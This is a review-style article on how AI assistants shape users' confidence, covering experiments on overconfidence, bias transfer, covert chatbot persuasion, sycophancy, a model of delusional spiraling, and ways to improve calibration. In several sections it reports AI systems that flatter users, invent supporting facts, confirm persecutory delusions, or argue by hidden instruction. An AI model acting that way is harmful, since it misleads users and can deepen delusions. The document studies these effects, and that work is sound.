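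### Novices who were better calibrated with AI

People with access to AI can also be better calibrated than people without it. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), biology novices worked on difficult biology questions, some for many hours. One group could use several leading 2025 language models, and the other could use only the internet without AI.

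Both groups were very overconfident, but at every confidence level above 40%, the language model group was right more often than the internet group. When people reported 100% confidence, their average accuracy was about 45% in the language model group and about 35% in the internet group.

This comparison holds confidence constant, whereas the table above compares averages, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose people with AI are right 45% of the time when they report 100% confidence and 25% of the time when they report 40%, while people without it are right 35% and 20% of the time. The AI users are better calibrated at both levels. But if they report 100% three quarters of the time and the others do so only a quarter of the time, with everyone reporting 40% otherwise, the AI users' average overconfidence is 45 points and the others' is about 31. Zhang and colleagues found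 that people with language models were more confident overall, so their better calibration curve doesn't show whether they were less overconfident on average.

The samples were also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, and 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few people with unusual ratings could have shifted the curves. But the result fits the other experiments, since the control group could search the web and was still often sure of wrong answers. People were more confident when they used AI, but in this case they also got enough more answers right that more of their confidence was justified.

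### Where does the extra confidence come from?

One explanation is that people mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results with earlier research on internet search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet made people overrate how well they could explain things. Psychologists attribute this to transactive memory, the habit of relying on a partner to remember things. For example, someone whose spouse knows the family birthdays can come to feel she knows them too.

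Participants in the film experiments rated their confidence in their answer, which was often the assistant's. Someone who knows she has never noticed the uniforms, but thinks the assistant is right three times out of four, should be 75% confident in an answer she takes from it. To find out whether participants mistook the AI's knowledge for their own, researchers would have to ask them how well they could do alone.

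Fernandes and colleagues asked participants in their first experiment how many of the 20 problems they would solve without AI. Participants estimated 11.6 before starting, and gave the same estimate after doing all 20 with ChatGPT. That was about two more than comparable people solved without AI, but lower than the 13.6 guessed by people in the second experiment who had worked alone. Using ChatGPT raised participants' opinion of it, from better than 70% of AI systems to better than 76%, but not their opinion of themselves. However, participants were asked separately about performance with AI, without AI and by the AI alone, which may have reminded them of a distinction they would otherwise have missed.

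People may be more likely to misjudge their own ability when they use AI to learn. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT improved students' results on math practice problems by 48%, but left them 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), the students with unrestricted access didn't realize they had done worse. They seem to have taken their good practice results as evidence that they had learned the material.

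A simpler explanation for the law-test results is that people overrated ChatGPT. They guessed that it would have solved about 17 or 18 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7. Someone who copies answers from an assistant she thinks is right nearly 90% of the time will expect to score nearly 90%, even if she doesn't overrate her own ability. In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Some of their trust in ChatGPT may have come from how certain it sounded, since Li and colleagues found that people's confidence tends to move toward an AI's.

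Fluency could explain why people overrate an assistant. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by Koriat and Bjork, who found that learners become overconfident when material feels easy to process. A well-written answer may feel right for the same reason. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence but not their ability to recognize right answers, which fits this explanation. However, none of the experiments in this section compared a fluent assistant with a clumsy one, and the model in the film experiments was instructed to answer briefly, so an answer evidently doesn't need to be long to convince people.

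People may also miss their errors because AI saves them the effort of thinking. Struggling with a problem is a sign that the answer may be wrong, and people miss that sign when they paste the problem into a chat window. The evidence is mixed. In Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment, people with ChatGPT took about 52 minutes on average, compared with about 25 for people without it, though they may have spent the extra time reading and typing instead of reasoning. In the first experiment, participants found the problems slightly harder than they had expected, even with ChatGPT's help. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) overestimated how much time and effort an assistant would save them on simple tasks.

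### Is it unreasonable to trust a usually reliable assistant?

People who follow an assistant's advice without checking it may be acting sensibly. If the assistant is right more often than they are, checking every answer wastes time and overriding it makes them less accurate. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and can be the best policy when the AI has better information.

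Marcoccia and colleagues designed their experiments to rule out this defence. They argue that because the assistant was nearly always wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But whether relying on it was sensible depends on what participants could have known about the advice, not on how good it was. The researchers didn't tell participants that they had picked questions the model would get wrong, and gave them no feedback. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Someone used to models like these could reasonably have been about 75% confident.

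As with the earlier quiz questions, giving up a correct answer isn't necessarily a mistake. People in the film experiments had little confidence in their own answers, so it made sense to defer to an assistant they believed was usually right. Their trust was misplaced, but more because they had poor information about the assistant than because they reasoned badly.

The defence is weaker for the puzzles, because people could have checked the answers themselves. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which contradicts the question. People can notice this without knowing how reliable the chatbot is. With incentives and feedback, they rejected twice as many wrong answers, so many of them had been able to check. It is less clear that they should have checked without a reward, since a wrong answer to an unpaid puzzle has no consequences.

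Even people with feedback had little chance to learn how reliable the chatbot was. It was available on six puzzles, and if they consulted it about half the time, as in the other experiments, they saw only about three of its answers. Regular users see far more answers but get no feedback on many of them.

Better assistants would reduce overconfidence even if people's judgment didn't improve. If users of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had guessed 17 out of 20 with a model that solved 19, they would have underestimated their scores. But the remaining errors could be just as hard to notice. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had otherwise behaved as they did in the third experiment, their average overconfidence would have fallen from 26 points to about 10. On the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, they would still have been overconfident by about 45 points.

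## Do the effects last, and do they build up over many conversations?

Most experiments on AI and confidence last minutes, while many people consult the same assistant for months. Some effects outlast the conversation. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence stayed closer to the AI's after the AI was gone. Believers in conspiracy theories were still less sure of them two months after a chat with GPT-4 Turbo. The effect of hearing the same thing repeatedly is much less clear. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which tested the effect of prepared AI answers, leaves open whether repeated exposure could gradually influence people, including those who start with strong convictions.

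### People can pick up an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied repeated exposure within a single session. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these judgements, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When answers are noisy, a classifier can reduce its errors by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every group sad.

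Fifty new people then judged 300 groups of faces with this AI. For each group, they answered, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The main measure was the answer they gave before seeing the AI's. Before they worked with the AI, 49.9% of their answers were "more sad". With it, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first of six rounds to 61.4% in the last.

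People who instead saw another person's answers showed no significant change. But those human partners were less biased than the AI, answering "more sad" only 55% of the time. Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups about whether their partner was a person or an AI, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
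|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 3.9 points |
| A person | AI | 2.5 points |
| A person | A person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the AI's answers and the AI label made the bias grow faster. A human partner as biased as the AI would probably have passed on some of the bias too.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points shifted people's estimates by 2 points. In a follow-up, 50 people used only this algorithm, and the shift averaged 5 points and grew from round to round. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

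These results are about people's answers, not their confidence, but they still matter for calibration because someone who has picked up a bias without noticing has no reason to become less sure. The biased algorithm shifted people's estimates of the dots to one side but didn't measurably increase their average error. Glickman and Sharot replicated their main findings in follow-up experiments, including one in which AI-generated pictures made people more likely to think that a financial manager would be a white man. They didn't test how long any of the effects last.

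### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion over a much longer period. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

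Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

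The main reason is that people rarely discuss basic income. The chatbot brought it up in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. Even those who did encounter the arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a typical hidden argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 words in the open chat.

The effect didn't build up over time in the weekly surveys, either. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest chances, but their opinions didn't shift any more.

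The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, when many of the hidden arguments were already weeks old. Some of that effect probably fades. During the first four weeks, the researchers had also paid participants to discuss social media, some with a chatbot that presented it favourably and others with a balanced one. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

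Velez and colleagues measured what people thought of the policy, not how sure they were. Their chatbot could also contradict the user only when the conversation gave it an opening. A flattering assistant has many more opportunities, because it only has to agree with the ideas users bring to it.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment that measured people's confidence in their beliefs. The researchers instructed an AI to strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, to weaken them, or to talk about something non-political. The political conversations reduced confidence for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no evidence that such conversations could increase it. In contrast, Rathje and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made people about 4 points more certain of their political views, though a study can easily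 miss an effect of that size.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

The most direct evidence on flattery over time comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, they rated how certain they were of their perspective.

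Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those with the neutral one. Much of the difference between the sycophantic and challenging groups therefore seems to have come from the challenging assistant. Cheng and colleagues' results could be read the same way, but their study had no neutral group for comparison.

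Compared with the neutral assistant, three weeks of flattery also didn't make people less intellectually humble or more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that self-ratings rose after a short chat. But people with the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice, so flattery may affect what people do even if it doesn't make them more confident.

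The experiment is a weak test of whether confidence in one belief can build up, because participants chose a topic from a list for each conversation and the assistant remembered nothing from earlier ones. The results may not apply to someone who returns every day to the same theory with an assistant that remembers it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days, and some of the models used earlier conversations to personalise their replies. Personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information, but those outcomes don't show whether it made them surer of their beliefs.

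Over a longer period, flattery might also affect confidence by making people less likely to hear corrections from others. By the end of the three weeks, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives slightly lower than the neutral group did (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people.

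### How certainty could spiral

Allan Brooks became convinced of a false discovery in three weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, explains how this could happen even to someone who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. In their model, a user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, and each round of conversation has four steps:

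1. The user states one of the claims, choosing it in proportion to her belief, as in Batista and Griffiths' model.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one at random and reports it honestly. In a flattering reply, it reports whatever best supports the claim she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
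4. The user updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from 50%, she will be more than 99% sure of a claim once she has seen 12 more reports for it than against it.

The spiral comes from a feedback loop. The surer the user is of the false claim, the more often she states it, and the more often the chatbot supports it:

chance that the next report supports the false claim = π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4

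In this formula, p is her confidence in the false claim and π is the share of replies that are flattering. When this chance is above 50%, the reports tend to strengthen her false belief. If 80% of replies are flattering, that happens once she is more than 52.5% sure of the false claim.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a flattering chatbot that reports only true facts. Sometimes both available facts support the true claim, so the chatbot has none that supports a user who has stated the false one. This makes a spiral harder to start, but not impossible. The table shows how confident in the false claim a user must be, under the model's settings, before the chatbot's reports tend to make her more confident.

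| Share of flattering replies | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | Never happens |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 52.5% | 76% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. When every reply was flattering and the chatbot could invent facts, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened.

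Warning a simulated user that the chatbot might flatter her helped, but did not solve the problem. She estimated from its replies how often it flattered her, and she spiralled much less often. She could recognise a chatbot that flattered her most of the time, but one that did so in 10% to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one did. Flattery was harder to detect when the chatbot reported only true facts, probably because selected facts look more like ordinary evidence than made-up ones do.

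Information that doesn't depend on the user's stated opinion can break the loop. Gemini's verdict seems to have done this for Brooks. A user could also ask about both claims without revealing which one she favours, so that the chatbot can't tailor its answer to her opinion. Chandra and colleagues recommend that developers reduce sycophancy, since neither factual accuracy nor warnings fully prevented spirals.

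The model shows that a spiral doesn't require irrationality or mental illness, but it can't show how common spirals are. The simulated user learns about the claim only from the chatbot and treats every report as new evidence. Real users can ask a friend or search the web. If they also give a chatbot's information too little weight, as Kong and colleagues' participants did, they would need many more rounds to become certain.

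### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations. In about one in 1,300 (0.076%), the assistant's behaviour could have severely distorted the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of such beliefs.

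Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at these low rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

The conversations often resembled the loop in the model. The assistant more often validated what users already believed than invented something new. It sometimes replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" to users who thought that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Users typically asked for validation and built on the replies, and in most conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the distortion grew over time. Users also gave such conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual, so a company that relies on these ratings could mistake distortion for good service.

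The exact rates are uncertain. The classifier came within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that if the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, about two thirds of the cases it flagged as severe would be mistakes. But the researchers could detect an adopted belief only if the user revealed it in the conversation, so they think they probably missed many cases.

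The rates are also per conversation, not per person. A few heavy users could account for many of the harmful conversations, or one harmful conversation could be part of a year of harmless use. The transcripts also can't show what users would have believed without the assistant.

### Do chatbots cause delusions?

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases, and reports had linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

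Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other, so that a vulnerable user becomes more attached to the chatbot, more isolated from other people and more convinced of a harmful belief. They call this bidirectional belief amplification. Their framework is meant for studying the problem and doesn't show how often it happens.

Case reports can't establish that a chatbot caused someone's delusions, because they don't show what would have happened without it. Some people develop delusions every year for other reasons. If one adult in 10,000 did, that would be 100,000 people a year among a billion chatbot users, and many of them would probably discuss their beliefs with a chatbot. Hundreds of striking cases could therefore occur even if chatbots caused none of them.

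The illness may also come before the heavy chatbot use. A person in the early stages of a psychotic or manic episode may sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. The long conversations would then be a symptom of the illness, although they could also make it worse. Other causes may also be present, as with Torres, since ketamine can itself distort a person's sense of reality. And journalists and support groups hear about cases in which someone already suspects the chatbot, not about people whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion.

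Detailed records can make a causal explanation more or less plausible. Chat logs, such as those studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), can show whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea and how the chatbot answered the user's doubts. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT's repeated reassurances and his change of mind after Gemini's assessment suggest that ChatGPT helped to sustain his belief, but they don't show that he would never have formed it without ChatGPT.

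Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment found no rise in certainty, but that doesn't rule out such harm either. Each group in the experiment had about 340 people, so if a flattering assistant led one user in 2,000 into a delusion, a group would most likely contain no cases. An assistant's developer could run a large enough test by randomly giving some users a less sycophantic version. If each user contributed one conversation, about 100,000 conversations per version would usually be enough to detect a halving of the 0.048% rate that Sharma and colleagues found.

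## Which exercises and feedback help users judge themselves accurately?

People can learn to judge themselves better even if the assistant stays the same. They can write down an answer before opening the chat, look for reasons why they might be wrong, or keep score of their past answers. Researchers have tested many such methods, but most studies recorded only whether people followed bad advice or gave more right answers. Those results don't show whether people judge themselves accurately, because someone who stops copying an assistant's mistakes can still be 90% sure of answers that are right half the time.

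### Three ways to calibrate confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, measured calibration directly. Participants in their three experiments predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the task that Li and colleagues later used. For each participant, Ma and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated:

calibration error = Σ over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

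In the first experiment, 94 people made 20 predictions with an AI adviser. Those with larger calibration errors gave more wrong final answers, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Some of this link arises because a person who gets many questions wrong tends to score badly on both measures. Showing people the AI's confidence did not significantly change their calibration or accuracy.

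The second experiment compared three calibration methods with a control group. The 241 participants made 10 ordinary predictions and then 20 more using one of the methods, all without AI.

| Method | What participants did | Calibration error | Accuracy | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the Opposite | Before rating their confidence, named facts that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they could be wrong | Lower than control | Higher than control | More complex and mentally demanding |
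| Thinking in Bets | Before rating their confidence, could bet up to 10 coins on their answer | No significant difference | Higher | No detectable harm to the experience |
| Calibration Status Feedback | Beforehand, made 20 extra predictions, learned the truth after each, and saw their own calibration curve | Lower | Higher | Extra time |

People in the control group were the worst calibrated, but they were more satisfied that their confidence was appropriate than people who used Think the Opposite or received feedback.

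Ma and colleagues suggest that the bets may have failed because the coins weren't motivating enough. The largest possible bet was worth five cents. But larger sums might not have helped, because participants won or lost exactly what they bet. Anybody more than 50% sure would expect to earn the most by betting all 10 coins, so the bets gave them no reason to work out whether they were 55% or 95% sure.

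A payment based on the Brier score would give users an incentive to state their confidence accurately. If a person's true chance of being right is p and she states f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). This is lowest, and therefore best, when she states exactly p.

It's less clear that the other two methods taught people to judge themselves. Both groups also got more answers right, which makes overconfident people better calibrated even if they feel just as sure as before. The feedback group had practised on 20 extra cases with the answers, so its members may simply have learned the task. No method significantly reduced the share of answers that were confident but wrong, or hesitant but right.

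Calibration error is also a noisy measure with so few answers. A perfectly calibrated person who spreads 20 answers evenly over five confidence levels, from 55% to 95%, will have an average error of about 16 points by chance alone. A perfectly calibrated person who says 75% for all 20 will average about 8. A method could therefore lower the error just by making people use fewer confidence levels.

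### Does better calibration help people use AI?

In Ma and colleagues' third experiment, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Everyone then made predictions with an AI adviser that was right 75% of the time. People in the feedback group were better calibrated in their first answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident, which is a sensible rule when both are well calibrated. Their final answers were also more accurate than the other group's.

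Most of that gain seems to have come before the AI was involved. People who had received feedback got 78% of their first answers right, and their accuracy didn't improve significantly after they saw the AI's advice. When people initially disagreed with the AI, the two groups' final answers were about equally accurate. The feedback group rejected good advice less often by Ma and colleagues' measure, but followed bad advice just as often. That measure counts every wrong final answer given when the AI was right as a rejection, so it also improves when people know the task better.

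Going with the more confident party also led to mistakes when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. In those cases, people who had received feedback made more errors than those who hadn't. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend making sure the AI's confidence is well calibrated before trying to calibrate the user's.

Later work adds some support for the general idea. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) estimates from an experiment with 121 people that moving users' confidence to a suitable level could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. This is an upper bound, since a working system would have to detect when a user's confidence needs adjusting, and simple models predicted people's confidence with only 67% accuracy.

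*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports two memory experiments in which participants could set reminders instead of relying on recall. People who predicted their performance and then received feedback became better calibrated and used reminders better. Predicting without feedback didn't significantly reduce bias.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing designs stop people from accepting an AI's answer automatically, for example by delaying the answer or requiring users to commit to their own first. According to the review of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026), this works more reliably than showing an explanation with the AI's answer. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task.

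Forcing people to think doesn't always work, though. Three such methods failed to reduce the AI's influence in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were least effective among people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

These results are about reliance, the usual measure in research on cognitive forcing. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) examines trust, overreliance and how critically people believe they are thinking.

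People who answer a question before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled by AI advice if they first worked out their own response to a classroom problem. But according to the paper, people may become attached to their first answer and reject good advice.

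*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* contains some evidence on this risk. In one version of its task, people judged whether two faces matched and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They kept 84% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and 41% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. So they stuck to some mistakes, but they defended right answers much more often than they would have by chance. Overall performance did not differ significantly between this version and one that always showed the advice. The study measured confidence in only one version, so the results don't show which version left people better calibrated.

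For longer tasks, the benefit depends on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to read seven documents about a polluted water supply and write an essay on whether a city should accept the polluter's offer. Some had a chatbot throughout, some only in the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

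| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who started alone and got the chatbot late did significantly worse than those who had it from the start. With 30 minutes, starting alone seemed better, but the differences between individual groups were not statistically significant. In the longer session, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and the two groups made a similar number of arguments. Some of those who got it late had argued only against the offer, then used the chatbot to find points in its favour.

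Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between groups, although their essays did. The questions were about critical thinking in general, so the ratings can't show whether participants knew how good their essays were. But anyone relying on such a questionnaire would have missed the chatbot's effect.

If the user answers first and keeps her answer from the AI, the AI's agreement is also more informative, because the AI can't simply repeat what she wrote. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the AI often seems to have repeated the clinicians' diagnoses.

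### Explaining the answer and reflecting on one's AI use

People who have just read a clear explanation may think they understand it until they try to explain it themselves. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested a chatbot that asked users to explain ideas back to it. They compared it with an ordinary chatbot and two other teaching designs in a study of 85 participants.

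When the task was to learn a concept, users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on a test. People who had to explain the concept rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining brought people's perceived understanding closest to their actual understanding.

That is plausible, but the groups had only about 21 people each, and the difference in test scores was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A rating of 4.65 also can't show how overconfident anyone was, because it isn't a prediction of a test score. The ordinary chatbot gave longer answers than the others, which may have contributed to the feeling of understanding.

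Other studies ask people to reflect on how they use AI. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely became more confident even when some of its advice was wrong. Students randomly assigned to reflect accepted less of the wrong advice and judged more accurately how much they had relied on ChatGPT, though this is different from knowing how often they were right.

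*Designing Against Deskilling* reports an experiment in which 704 British adults practised fractions and then took a six-question test without help. During practice, most had an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers on request. After each problem, some saw a short note on how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. A note might point out, for example, that they had read the working instead of doing it. By design, the notes didn't tell people to use AI less or comment on whether their answers were right.

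People who received these notes asked for the full answer on about 5 percentage points fewer problems and scored about 5 points higher on the test. Both effects were modest and only just significant in the main analysis. But the notes didn't improve people's self-judgment. Before the test, all the groups underestimated their scores, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average. Neither the size of this error nor the sensitivity of people's confidence differed significantly between groups. That makes sense, because the notes contained no information about whether people were right.

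### Practice without AI and lessons about it

There is surprisingly little evidence that practising without AI improves calibration, even though people who never work without it have little chance to find out what they can do alone. In the fractions experiment, a group that practised without AI scored 65% on the test, not significantly different from the 62% scored by people who had the assistant but no notes or special rewards. The group without AI also guessed its score no more accurately.

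*Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of a statistics course, found that students without a chatbot tended to be overconfident, while those with unrestricted access to one tended to be underconfident. Students who had a chatbot and guidance on how to use it were most often well calibrated. The paper treats these results as exploratory, but they suggest that working alone may not prevent overconfidence.

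Working alone may do more to help people judge when the assistant is useful. In an experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, some participants did their first two tasks alone and others did them with AI. Those who had worked alone later chose AI for 27.7% of tasks, compared with 44.5% for the others. They were also more likely to recognize that the easy tasks were faster without AI.

Lessons about AI have a similar gap between what they teach and what researchers measure. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model in training scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a control group. Their scores for recognizing AI persuasion were not significantly higher, and the questionnaire didn't measure calibration. Greater literacy may not improve self-judgment, since people who claimed to know more about AI overestimated their law-test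 scores slightly more.

*Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025) comes closer to testing whether training helps users judge themselves accurately. Computer science students were taught to ask a chatbot for help with learning instead of asking for solutions. Before the lessons, their confidence in their ability to learn with AI was unrelated to how well they wrote prompts (a correlation of −0.15). The paper reports that the lessons raised students' view of their ability and made it more accurate, but the statistics imply a sample of only about 22 students. Even a strong correlation would show only that more confident students tended to write better prompts, and all of them could still overestimate or underestimate their ability.

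### Why feedback helps more than payment

Payment gives people a reason to judge themselves carefully, but it doesn't tell them how often they are wrong. In the experiments covered here, it did little for calibration:

- Ma and colleagues promised everyone a dollar for more than 90% accuracy, including the control group, which had the worst calibration.
- The bonus for accurate guesses in Fernandes and colleagues' second law-test experiment didn't stop people from overestimating their scores.
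- In the film experiments, people with AI remained far too confident even with money at stake.
- In *Designing Against Deskilling*, a correct answer earned fewer points if people had asked the assistant for more of the solution. They used the assistant less, but didn't do better on the test or judge themselves more accurately.

Outcome feedback, or information about whether each answer was right, has a better record. It accompanied the improved calibration in Ma and colleagues' experiments and in the reminder experiments. It also made a consistently wrong adviser less persuasive in the quiz experiments, and Li and colleagues found that it reduced the influence of the AI's confidence. In the fractions experiment, everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, which may be why no group overestimated its score.

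A little feedback isn't always enough. Over Shaw and Nave's seven puzzles, feedback and payment together made no reliable difference to people's confidence.

To learn about their own judgment, people also need feedback on the answer they gave before they saw the AI's. Li and colleagues describe earlier research in which users lost confidence in themselves when an AI became less accurate, because they were getting bad news about decisions they had made with it. Conversely, users of a very good assistant may credit themselves if they keep hearing that the joint answer was right.

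### A confidence log

Anyone can collect this kind of feedback with a notebook. Suppose a trainee accountant has 20 yes-or-no questions about tax rules. For each one, she writes down her answer and how sure she is, then asks an AI assistant, and later checks the official guidance. Her log of first answers looks like this:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right answers if well calibrated | Actual right answers |
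|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 15.2 | 11 |

Her average confidence was 76%, which implies 15.2 correct answers out of 20, but she got 11 right (55%), so she was overconfident by 21 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated person with the same confidence ratings would get 11 or fewer right less than 3% of the time, so this is unlikely to be bad luck. Her Brier score is 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by writing 50% next to every answer.

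In the log, her confidence also seems unrelated to whether she was right. She got three of the five answers she was least sure of right, but only three of the six she was most sure of. Her sensitivity is 0.47, about the same as chance. If she subtracted 21 points from every rating, her average confidence would match her accuracy, but she still wouldn't know which answers to check.

Twenty answers can reveal a large problem but can't measure it precisely. Her long-run accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between 34% and 74%, so her true overconfidence could be anywhere from 2 to 42 percentage points. She might start by checking every answer she feels 90% sure of, and revise her ratings as she logs more answers.

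A user can learn more by also recording her final answer and her confidence in it after reading the AI's reply. If her accuracy rises from 55% to 75% and her confidence from 76% to 90%, the assistant has helped her, and her overconfidence has shrunk from 21 points to 15. If her confidence rises by the same amount but her accuracy stays at 55%, her overconfidence has grown to 35 points.

### When nobody can supply the answer

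People bring chatbots many questions, such as whether they should have taken another job, that never get a clear answer. Think the Opposite is the only one of Ma and colleagues' successful methods that works without an answer key. It takes effort, so it suits important decisions better than quick ones.

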